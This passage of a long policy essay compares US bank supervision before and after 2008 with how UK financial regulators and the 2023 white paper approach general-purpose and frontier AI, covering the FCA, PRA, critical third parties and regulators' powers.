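The conversion took effect on 12 March 2007, according to the OCC. Bank of America took over Countrywide less than sixteen months later, on 1 July 2008, so the OTS is unlikely to have caused Countrywide's troubles. Pay-option loans were already a major part of the company's business while the OCC and the Fed supervised it. The documents are better evidence of what Countrywide wanted from a regulator and how willing the OTS was to offer it.

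The stricter regulators had also been slow to act. Examiners from the Fed and other agencies studied six lenders, including Countrywide, and found a rapid increase in risky loans. Together, the six made almost half of the country's mortgages. The agencies responded with nonbinding guidance. Opposition from the OTS helped delay it by almost a year, and lenders and members of Congress also resisted. Susan Bies, then a Fed governor, recalled concern that tighter standards for the Fed's banks would disadvantage them against mortgage companies the Fed did not supervise.

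Yet the Fed could have set standards for those companies too. A 1994 law allowed it to write rules against abusive mortgage lending that applied to every lender, but it did not adopt broad rules until July 2008. The Fed had a horizontal power within a divided system and barely used it before the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticised a "race to the weakest supervisor" but rejected the idea that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system.

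### The same bank under two supervisors

The AIG and Countrywide cases cannot show how much difference a regulator makes, because both companies had some choice over who supervised them. A risky bank may look for a lenient regulator, so its later failure may be due more to the bank than to its supervision. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by studying banks that had to alternate between two supervisors.

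Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternate in examining many state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The federal examiners come from the Fed or the FDIC, depending on the bank. State and federal examiners use the same rating system, CAMELS, which runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. It covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

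This rotation made it possible to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. A bank's condition may change between two examinations, but the order of examiners is set in advance. Over many examinations, banks should therefore deteriorate about as often before a state visit as before a federal one. If federal examiners still lower ratings more often, the likely reason is that they judge banks more strictly.

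Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The difference was largest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. Banks tidied their accounts slightly before federal examinations, which suggests that the real difference in strictness was larger than the measured one.

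Leniency appeared to do harm, since states whose supervisors were softer than the federal ones had more bank failures and got less money for the assets of failed banks. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because states differ in many ways and supervisors did not rotate among them. State supervisors were particularly lenient when local unemployment was high and when they were short of money and qualified staff. The study found no evidence that they were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

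The state regulators' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers a long objection to an earlier draft. It said the study was wrong to treat state and federal examinations as separate, because the examiners shared information, often worked together and could change a rating between examinations. It also argued that a harsher rating was not necessarily more accurate. It added that a supervisor who knew the local economy might have good reasons for patience, and could make a bank fix a problem without downgrading it.

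The point about cooperation barely weakens the main finding. If state and federal examiners usually consulted each other, their ratings should have been more alike, yet a large difference remained. The argument about accuracy is stronger, because the rotation shows which supervisor is stricter but not which is right. The association also objected to the suggestion that banks had "captured" their state supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) had named capture as one explanation, but the 2013 version put more weight on concern for the local economy.

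Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, work presented at a Columbia University conference on bank regulation, used the same rotation to study what strictness does in a crisis. They compared banks whose federal examination happened to fall early in the financial crisis with banks that were due for a state one. At the end of 2007 the two groups had almost identical ratings, capital and bad loans. The researchers then estimated the effect of strict supervision:

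| Outcome | Average for the banks studied | Effect of strict supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | 3.2 percentage points higher |
| Time until failure, for banks that failed | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund, as a share of a failed bank's assets | 22% | 9 percentage points lower |
| Growth in lending, 2008 to 2013 | 14% | 6 percentage points lower |

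Strict supervisors closed more banks, and closed them sooner and more cheaply. The estimated savings are uncertain because they are based on only 116 failures. Some of the savings may also have come from closing banks that were in better shape, which is not clearly a success. Lending fell under strict supervisors. This may mean that banks stopped propping up hopeless borrowers, but loans to ordinary businesses fell too. Correia and colleagues leave open whether the benefits outweighed the costs, so the state supervisors' case for patience still partly stands.

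The ratings predicted imminent bank failures better than distant ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.96 at predicting failure within a year. For failures four to five years away they scored 0.66, while figures from banks' accounts scored 0.78. Regulators are now rewriting the system around a test of "material financial risk". *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the phrase was ambiguous. If examiners already disagree most where they have most discretion, an undefined phrase could make their ratings less consistent.

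### Dodd-Frank's council and the MetLife ruling

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act abolished the OTS, divided its work among the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC, and brought most swaps under regulation. It otherwise left the division between regulators largely intact, but added a council to monitor the financial system as a whole.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators. Its strongest power is to designate a nonbank company as a threat to financial stability, by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. The Fed then supervises the whole company and applies stricter requirements, whatever mix of insurance, lending and derivatives it sells. This is entity-based regulation, which depends on what a company is rather than on each product it sells.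 Proposals for regulating frontier AI developers also use this idea.

In 2013 the council designated AIG, the insurer Prudential and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. It added the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. She found that the council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but had instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. She also held that the council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife.

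GE Capital lost its designation in June 2016 after selling most of its lending businesses, which suggests that designation could encourage a company to reduce the risk it poses. AIG lost its designation in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. The government dropped its appeal in the MetLife case in January 2018. When the council proposed new guidance in March 2026, it had not designated a nonbank company for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

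The guidance has changed with the party in power. In 2019 the first Trump administration adopted an "activities-based" approach, under which the council first tries to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurs, usually through existing regulators. The Biden administration made designation easier in 2023. The 2026 proposal would largely restore the 2019 version, and Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) says it would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the council would designate a company only if the activities-based approach could not, or did not, deal with the risk adequately. The council would also have to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into financial trouble.

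Regulating an activity treats all the companies that do it alike, and avoids marking out a few as too important to fail. But it relies on some regulator having authority over the activity and being willing to use it. Before 2008, no regulator had that authority over AIG's swaps.

Estimating the likelihood of distress may be even harder. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and designation costs $1 billion a year. Designation is worthwhile if it reduces the annual chance of failure by more than 0.2 percentage points, but nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event that precisely. AIG might well have passed as safe. Until June 2007, Financial Products' models indicated that losses on the swaps were a remote possibility even in the worst case, and the rating agencies and AIG's auditor generally accepted the models' assumptions.

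The council continues to monitor the financial system. At its meeting on 29 September 2026, it heard about markets, household finances, fraud and the banking agencies' plans to simplify supervision, and approved a $9.3 million budget for the coming year (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

### A single consumer agency

Before Dodd-Frank, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting financial customers. The Act moved most of these powers to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in July 2011. The bureau could write rules for banks and other lenders, so a company in Countrywide's position could no longer escape its rules by changing charter. It also had no duty to keep banks profitable, a duty that might have conflicted with protecting their customers.

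Congress tried to protect the bureau from political pressure by giving it a single director and funding it through the Fed. The Supreme Court weakened that protection in 2020 by ruling that the president could dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 the second Trump administration appointed Russell Vought as acting director, and Vought ordered staff to stop nearly all their work. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a lawsuit by the staff union and others delayed the dismissals. In July Congress cut the maximum funding the bureau could request by almost half.

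Concentrating these powers closed gaps between regulators, but it also meant that one new director could weaken enforcement against thousands of companies at once. A hostile government would otherwise have had to weaken enforcement at seven separate agencies. State regulators and attorneys general can still bring their own cases, so the division between federal and state authority, which had caused trouble in bank supervision, provides some protection here.

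### Haldane's argument for simpler rules

The Dodd-Frank Act also produced a huge amount of detailed regulation. In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued in a paper with his colleague Vasileios Madouros that rules of this kind had become too complex to control a crisis. The Bank of England summarises the paper in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule of thumb, without calculating wind speed and spin, and Haldane thought regulators should learn from this.

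Conway, in *Bank Policymaker Calls For Less Financial Regulation*, reports Haldane's page counts:

| Law or agreement | Pages |
|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall Act, which separated American commercial and investment banks in 1933 | 37 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 848 |
| Rules completed under Dodd-Frank by July 2012 | 8,843 |
| Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital | 30 |
| Basel II | 347 |
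| Basel III | 616 |

The 8,843 pages covered only about a third of the rules that Dodd-Frank required. At that rate, the full set would exceed 26,000 pages. Haldane also found that Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for about every 300 by 2011.

The paper also tested simple measures against complex ones, because page counts do not prove that the rules work badly. For about 100 of the world's largest banks, it tested whether capital at the end of 2006 distinguished those that later failed from those that survived. The leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, did, but the risk-weighted Basel ratio did not reliably do so. In further tests, complicated models needed a great deal of data before they beat simple ones. When there are few past failures to learn from, a formula with many parts can fit coincidences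 in the data that will not recur.

The evidence does not favour simple measures in every case. Studies of ordinary American banks, which fail more often than giant banks and so provide more data, have found less difference between the two ratios. A leverage ratio also treats a government bond and a risky loan of the same size alike, so a bank that faces no other limit has a reason to choose the risky loan. Kwak's *Simple or Complex?* describes the opposing view that a complicated world needs complicated rules. But complicated rules still have to be based on experience, and there is little experience of giant banks failing and even less of frontier AI.

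Haldane's argument is mainly about how detailed the rules should be, and it gives little reason to prefer many regulators to one. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, reported that readers had widely misunderstood the speech, with the *Wall Street Journal* taking it as a case against hiring more examiners and bloggers as a case for breaking up big banks. AIG's swaps business was subject to too few rules. A short rule requiring anyone who sold credit protection to hold capital against it, whatever their charter, would have addressed the danger directly.

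## Financial regulators facing general-purpose AI

British finance is a good test of how far a sector regulator can control general-purpose AI. Its regulators license financial firms, can inspect them and can hold the firms' managers personally responsible. Since July 2026 they have also overseen some of the technology companies that banks depend on, though by late November 2026 these did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. These powers give regulators considerable control over how a bank uses a model, but much less over the model itself.

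### How existing duties reach a bank's AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no special rules for AI and relies instead on duties that apply whatever technology a firm uses. In June 2026 it confirmed that it did not plan any AI-specific rules, according to *AI in asset management*, by the accountancy firm Buzzacott.

Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, each of a bank's top managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the FCA can take action against that manager personally, provided it can show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager therefore cannot simply blame the software. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA holds the firm and its managers responsible whether they built an AI system or bought it.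 The FCA expects them to know how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how to control it in real time, including in a crisis.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is in effect a twelfth Principle added to the eleven that the FCA inherited. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the Duty could lead firms to tell customers when they use AI and to check that the AI does not discriminate against vulnerable people.

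Operational resilience rules cover services whose interruption would do serious harm, such as payments. For each service, a firm has to decide how much disruption is tolerable and make sure it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. If a bank's fraud checks run on an outside company's model, the bank needs a plan in case the model stops working.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, also issued principles in 2023 on managing the risk that a model is wrong. They apply to any kind of model, even one as simple as a credit score. In October 2025 the PRA discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to apply them to AI, including how to explain a model's output and have the model independently validated. Validation is harder with a general-purpose model, because a bank that buys one usually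 cannot see how the developer trained it.

### An AI adviser that forgets a deadline

Suppose a bank builds an investment adviser on a developer's general-purpose model. Early in a long conversation, a customer mentions that she needs her £20,000 savings for a house deposit next spring. The adviser later recommends a fund that invests in shares. She invests it all and loses £4,000 when the market falls by 20%. If 500 customers receive similar advice and each lose the same amount, the total is £2 million. The developer had recently updated the model, and the new version is worse at keeping track of details from early in a conversation. The bank tested the adviser before launch but not after the update.

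The harm was foreseeable, since a competent human adviser would not put a deposit due in a few months into shares. The FCA could make the bank switch off the adviser and trace and compensate the affected customers, much as firms had to after mis-selling payment protection insurance. It could also ask the responsible manager why nobody repeated the tests. Customers could complain to the financial ombudsman without going to court. The resilience rules would matter less, because the adviser never stopped working.

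The FCA would have far less control over the developer. It could demand all the bank's records, but the bank may never have received the developer's test results. A large bank might negotiate the right to see them, while a small one would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The FCA could also press every bank it supervises to stop using the model, and the developer might fix it to avoid losing so many customers. But the FCA could not order the developer to fix the model, or to warn a housing charity that uses the same version to advise tenants.

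If the customer had instead asked the developer's own chatbot, whether the FCA could intervene would have depended on what the chatbot did. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, set out expectations for technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The regulator was particularly concerned about AI agents, which use a model to take actions such as moving money or arranging a loan. According to Albu, the FCA warned that a company may need its authorisation for activities such as payment services, credit broking or financial advice, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

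A developer could therefore become a regulated financial firm, but only if it carries out activities that Parliament has decided to regulate. A recommendation to one customer may be regulated, while general information about saving may not be. The FCA accepts that the distinction is difficult when a model uses information about the user. Even an authorised developer would not need the FCA's permission to train a more powerful model.

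Regulators in other countries have similar difficulties. In January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a survey of how financial authorities supervise AI. According to PayTechLaw's summary, *AI in the Financial Sector*, the survey found that supervisors often understood AI systems less well than the firms using or supplying them. It also found that some risks began during training or in a supplier's decisions, where supervisors could not directly intervene. The OECD nevertheless recommended clearer guidance and better supervision rather than extensive new rules. This advice is reasonable for improving how banks use AI, but guidance to banks will not give regulators access to the developer.

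### The dispute over "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It made the criticism in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January after an inquiry of almost a year.

HFW's *AI in financial services*, a law firm's briefing on the report, lists the committee's concerns. Lenders and insurers could use AI to make decisions that customers could not understand, or to tailor products in ways that excluded the most disadvantaged. Chatbots could give misleading, unregulated financial advice, and criminals could use AI for fraud. The committee was also concerned about cyberattacks, dependence on a few American technology companies, and "herding" by AI traders. Herding could happen if many funds used similar models and all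 sold the same asset at once, with each sale lowering the price and prompting more sales.

The committee did not ask for a separate AI law. It thought the regulators had left firms to work out how existing rules applied, and it made three main recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the authorities had done by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Practical FCA guidance on consumer protection and managers' accountability by the end of 2026 | The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October |
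| AI-specific stress tests | The Bank of England said in April that it was analysing AI scenarios and simulating AI traders, but did not commit to a separate AI stress test |
| Designation of major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026 | The Treasury designated nine suppliers, including four cloud companies but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic |

Wiles (2026) reported in April, in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA had all rejected the "wait-and-see" label. They argued that existing rules already covered AI and said they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the most detailed defence in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

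Breeden pointed to a discussion paper in 2022, the PRA's model principles, a biennial survey of firms and a consortium of public and private experts. Many firms had said they saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found no sign that firms were yet using generative AI or agents in ways that could threaten the whole financial system. It expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank was also working with other countries to simulate how AI traders might herd and to test whether designers could give them objectives that made herding less likely.

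This is more than waiting, but most of the list is research, meetings and guidance, and Breeden gave no example of a bank that had to change or withdraw an AI system. Northern Rock failed while subject to a sound Principle on adequate resources, so having a duty that applies to AI does not show that anyone is checking whether firms meet it.

The committee also had a point about clarity. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says that firms liked the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations. HFW argues against detailed rules because they would soon be out of date and the Consumer Duty already covers harms such as the exclusion of disadvantaged customers. The two arguments are compatible, since a broad duty can be the right legal requirement and still need examples of how it applies.

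The FCA published such examples on 19 October, covering the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, managers' accountability, and operational resilience. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms and on schemes in which firms can test AI with the regulator's support. This is probably more useful to a firm like the bank in the example than another general principle.

By then the FCA had also completed the Mills Review, a study of how AI might change retail finance into the 2030s. The review, published in July, left the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that within three to six months the FCA was to re-examine the boundary of what it regulates. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review concluded that Britain's principles offered a "credible foundation", but that firms' dependence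 on the same AI created risks that supervising individual firms does not cover.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

A bank remains responsible for a service when it pays another company to run it. Holding each bank responsible works less well when many banks use the same supplier. Each may have a sensible plan for switching to a competitor, but the competitor might not be able to take them all at once, and no single bank can fix that.

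The critical third parties regime gives regulators direct power over such suppliers. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators usually recommend suppliers for designation, but the Treasury can act without a recommendation. Once it has designated a supplier, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA can set and enforce rules for it, demand information and investigate, as HM Treasury (2024) explained in its policy on designation.

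The UK's critical third parties regime combines principles with more specific requirements. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* likens its six fundamental rules to the FCA's principles for financial firms. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* says that suppliers must also meet resilience requirements in areas such as governance and supply chain management.

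The regime took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury made the first designations, which the FCA's *Critical third parties* dates to 13 July 2026. They covered parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The EU had designated 19 technology companies under its own law in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). On 17 November 2026 the Treasury added BlackRock, which runs the Aladdin investment platform, the data company Bloomberg, and three suppliers of financial technology (Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3). The government expected the total to remain small, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

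OpenAI's absence is striking given how many financial firms use its models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI suppliers and 130 central banks and regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reports that 76% of the financial institutions relied on OpenAI. But widespread use does not by itself make a supplier critical, because a bank that uses a chatbot to draft emails could manage without it for a week.

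More of firms' important systems now depend on outside AI too. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that a survey by the Bank and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of firms' "high-materiality" systems, broadly those that matter most to them. The figure does not show how many of those systems rely on the same developer or how many could switch to another, and the regulators would need to know both before deciding whether a developer was critical. Breeden said that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been left out because of decisions so far, not because the law prevents their designation.

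Designation would still leave a good deal uncovered. It applies to the services on which the financial system depends, not to the whole company. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, but overseeing a cloud service does not automatically give regulators oversight of the models sold through it. The regime also focuses mainly on keeping services running. In the earlier example, the model worked without interruption while giving bad advice, so a developer with excellent resilience could have caused the same losses.

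The regulators have asked for views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Funding matters because supervisors will need the time and technical knowledge to challenge some of the world's largest technology companies.

### The response to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that experts believed could exploit software vulnerabilities at scale. PYMNTS reported warnings that it could threaten banks' older computer systems. Unlike the faulty adviser, such a model can put a bank at risk even if the bank never uses it, because attackers might use it against the bank.

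A taskforce of regulators and firms had already published two scenarios in which attackers used new AI tools, so that banks could test their defences. The FCA told the Treasury Committee that the cyber threat from AI needed a system-wide response, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Buzzacott reports that the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May urging financial firms to strengthen their cyber resilience against frontier AI.

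This was useful advice, since a bank that repairs a weakness is safer whichever model an attacker uses, but it covered only what banks could do. Anthropic decided what to train, how to test it and who could use it, and no British financial regulator had authority over those decisions. The Bank works with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, to understand the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability. That gives the Bank access to expertise, but AISI is not a regulator and cannot supply the authority the Bank lacks.

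### Lessons from 2008

Philipp Paech, a financial law scholar at the London School of Economics, thinks governments are repeating the mistakes that preceded the financial crisis. *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper written for the OECD, sets out the comparison. It uses eighteen case studies from the crisis and the later growth of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). The paper covers digital markets generally, including online platforms and AI.

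In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech identifies six problems common to finance and the digital economy and explains what regulators should learn from them. Regulators know less than companies, struggle to recognise systemic risk and cannot adapt quickly. Delay makes later intervention harder, rules may not work as intended, and countries find it difficult to coordinate.

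The first lesson is to collect information before a crisis. By 2008 a "shadow banking" sector of about $60 trillion was doing much of what banks do, and regulators monitored almost none of it. Financial authorities are now poorly informed about AI. The Cambridge survey found that only 24% of them collected data on how the industry was using it, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Britain is better placed because the Bank and the FCA run their own survey, but it takes place only every two years and could easily miss a rapid change.

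Paech also wants regulators to treat activities alike if they create the same risks, whatever the companies doing them are called. AIG's swaps, which escaped insurance regulation, show the danger of not doing so. The FCA's warning to technology companies that offer financial services follows the same reasoning. This principle is easier to apply when the new activity resembles an old one, as AI financial advice does. Training a model that can break into computer systems has no close equivalent among the activities that financial law covers.

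Authorities should prepare for emergencies too. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when officials could follow existing procedures. For AI, an emergency plan might specify who can order a company to withdraw a model, how the company would warn users and what banks would use instead. The resilience rules deal with what banks would use instead, but ordering a withdrawal and ensuring users are warned would need some authority over the developer.

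For *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, commissioned case studies of how Britain regulates finance, medicines and carbon emissions. *New rules?* concludes that AI needs independent regulators with legal powers, adequate money and room to adapt. It also recommends monitoring products after release and giving people a way to obtain redress, perhaps through an ombudsman. The hypothetical bank customer would already have an ombudsman, but a tenant who received bad advice from the housing charity's chatbot might not.

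They thought that regulators or other independent bodies, not the companies themselves, should lead the development of safety tests. Basel II is a cautionary example that supports this view, since it let large banks calculate the riskiness of their own assets. But AI developers know the most about their own models, so an independent tester would still need a lot of help from them.

Davies and Smakman also warn against asking a safety regulator to promote growth, which they say can compromise safety without much public benefit. The 2023 law that created the critical third parties regime gave the FCA and PRA a secondary objective to support competitiveness and growth. Breeden cited both aims in defending the Bank's approach to AI. The objective does not require light-touch supervision, but the FSA's experience suggests that political pressure to attract business can influence how closely a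 regulator supervises firms.

This evidence is only suggestive. Davies and Smakman relied on interviews, workshops and existing research, and compared only three areas of regulation. Case studies like theirs and Paech's can show how a regulator failed or improved, but they cannot establish how well the same reforms would work for frontier AI, which differs from finance in important ways.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

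A bank needs permission before it can open, and the regulator can later restrict or remove that permission, which gives supervisors leverage over the bank's managers. The FCA has no equivalent power over a developer that only trains models and sells access to them. Applying bank-style supervision to AI developers without requiring a licence would therefore leave out much of what makes banks cooperate.

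Finance also has a reasonably clear measure of safety. A bank with £100 billion in assets and £5 billion in capital can lose 5% of its assets before its shareholders' money is gone. The measure can be badly wrong, as it was at RBS, but regulators can at least recalculate it. Nobody can make a similar calculation of how close a frontier model is to causing a disaster. A test may show that a model can break into one kind of computer system, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. Without an agreed measure, regulators will find it hard to write a rule equivalent to a minimum capital requirement, or to tell whether a developer has reduced the risk.

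Regulators also disagree more about their goals in digital policy than in finance. Paech points out that after 2008 financial supervisors could at least agree on stability, while digital regulation involves conflicts over privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Better technical coordination will not settle those conflicts. But the contrast with finance is weaker for some specific risks than for AI policy as a whole. Governments that disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to say might still agree that a developer should not lose control of a model that can attack banks.

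And an agreed aim is not enough by itself, as the FSA's neglect of banks' soundness before 2008 showed.

Frontier AI may be easier to supervise than finance in two respects. There are thousands of financial firms but only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each developer closely. It could also be more open about its findings. A bank supervisor has to be careful about announcing that a bank is weak, because the news could start a run. A developer might lose customers after a warning about a dangerous model, but the warning would not make the model more dangerous unless it revealed how to misuse it.

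## The UK's reliance on existing regulators, 2023 to 2026

British regulators have more control over how firms use AI in finance than in most other industries. In 2023 the government decided to rely on existing regulators in the rest of the economy too. It passed no new law and asked them to apply five broad principles under existing ones. This let some regulators deal with AI in their own fields, but it gave no one general legal authority over the companies that train frontier models. By December 2026 two parliamentary committees had called for legislation, while ministers preferred to seek international agreement first.

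### The 2023 white paper

The Conservative government announced the approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The paper set out five principles: AI should be safe and secure, people should be able to find out when it is used and how it reaches decisions, it should be fair, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge decisions that harm them. Each regulator would work out what the principles required in its own field.

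The white paper's principles had no legal force, so a regulator could punish a breach only if an existing law covered the same conduct. The FSA, by contrast, could fine a bank for breaching one of its eleven Principles. The government expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the white paper's principles after a trial period, but it left office in July 2024 without doing so.

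Separate regulators might interpret the principles differently or miss risks that spanned their remits, so the government planned to carry out some central functions itself. It would monitor how the system was working, assess existing and new risks across the economy, help companies understand the rules and keep those rules compatible with other countries'. This work would give the government information but no new power over companies. If officials noticed that the same model was causing problems at a bank, a hospital and a school, they would still have to persuade someone else to act.

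The main argument for this design was that an AI system's danger depends on its use. The white paper argued that a chatbot that sorts customer service requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same regulation as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. A law that classified the technology itself would be too strict for the shop or too lax for the clinic. Existing regulators already understand such differences, while a new AI regulator would have to learn them for every industry.

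Regulators could also start at once. The EU had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and was still negotiating it when the white paper appeared. A British company selling diagnostic software already had to satisfy medical device law, and under the white paper it would not face a second set of rules with similar requirements. If the technology changed, a regulator could revise its guidance without waiting for Parliament.

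This is a good case for applications whose risks resemble those a regulator already handles, but a weaker one for the models underneath. The government acknowledged that general-purpose models raised difficult questions about who in the supply chain should be responsible, but thought it too early to regulate them specifically. Later in 2023, a House of Lords committee told the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, that people had noticed the government's emphasis shift from opportunity towards safety and risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

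### Regulators' money and powers

In February 2024 the government gave regulators £10 million to build their AI expertise, enough to employ 100 specialists for one year at £100,000 each across all the regulators. That May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the funding clearly insufficient but still judged the sectoral approach right, as wired-gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reported. A Lords committee had already asked the government to staff its central support teams faster and to give some regulators powers to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

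Three regulators that differed greatly in size and reach described their position to MPs and peers in February 2026. The session is transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

| Regulator | Remit | Resources or powers it described |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Communications, including broadcasting, post and online safety | About 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning |
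| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Personal data, across the whole economy | New powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Discrimination and human rights, across most of the economy | A budget of £17.1 million, frozen since 2012 |

The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that the freeze amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. If that figure allows for inflation, £17.1 million now buys what about £11 million did before. The commission has also taken on extra duties over that time, and it expected only a small increase in funding in the coming year. Discrimination is one of the most common worries about AI in hiring, lending and policing, so the shortage of money matters beyond the commission itself.

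Andrew Breeze of Ofcom could not immediately think of a harm that none of the three regulators covered. But he said new products could fall at the blurred edge of Ofcom's remit or turn out to be outside it, and gave AI chatbots and image generators as examples. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and that the government was seeking powers to bring them in.

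Ofcom and the ICO shared an office and belonged to a joint forum of digital regulators, through which they had worked with the EHRC on fairness in AI. But Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, established that none of the three could refuse approval for a new AI product. The ICO came closest, because organisations must consult it before some high-risk uses of personal data, but it had "no veto as such". Chakrabarti compared this unfavourably with medicines, which need approval before doctors can prescribe them.

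Breeze answered that the comparison depended on whether AI was more like a drug or more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly regulate through its uses. If Parliament created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson thought the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work, and then look for remaining gaps. This is sensible advice about discrimination and online harm, but more money would not give any of these bodies powers that Parliament had not granted.

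### People whom existing law protects poorly

Some activities have no strong sector regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), pointed to recruitment and employment, parts of the public sector such as policing and benefits, and ordinary private businesses such as shops. The white paper's principles applied to all of them in theory, but it was often unclear who would put them into practice.

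In a legal analysis for the institute, AWO, a data rights law firm, examined the effect on individuals. It considered hypothetical cases in which AI managed people at work, helped assess a mortgage application and advised people claiming benefits. For each case, it asked whether the law would protect someone in practice, not just whether a law applied. It found that data protection and equality law often failed to prevent harm or provide a realistic route to compensation.

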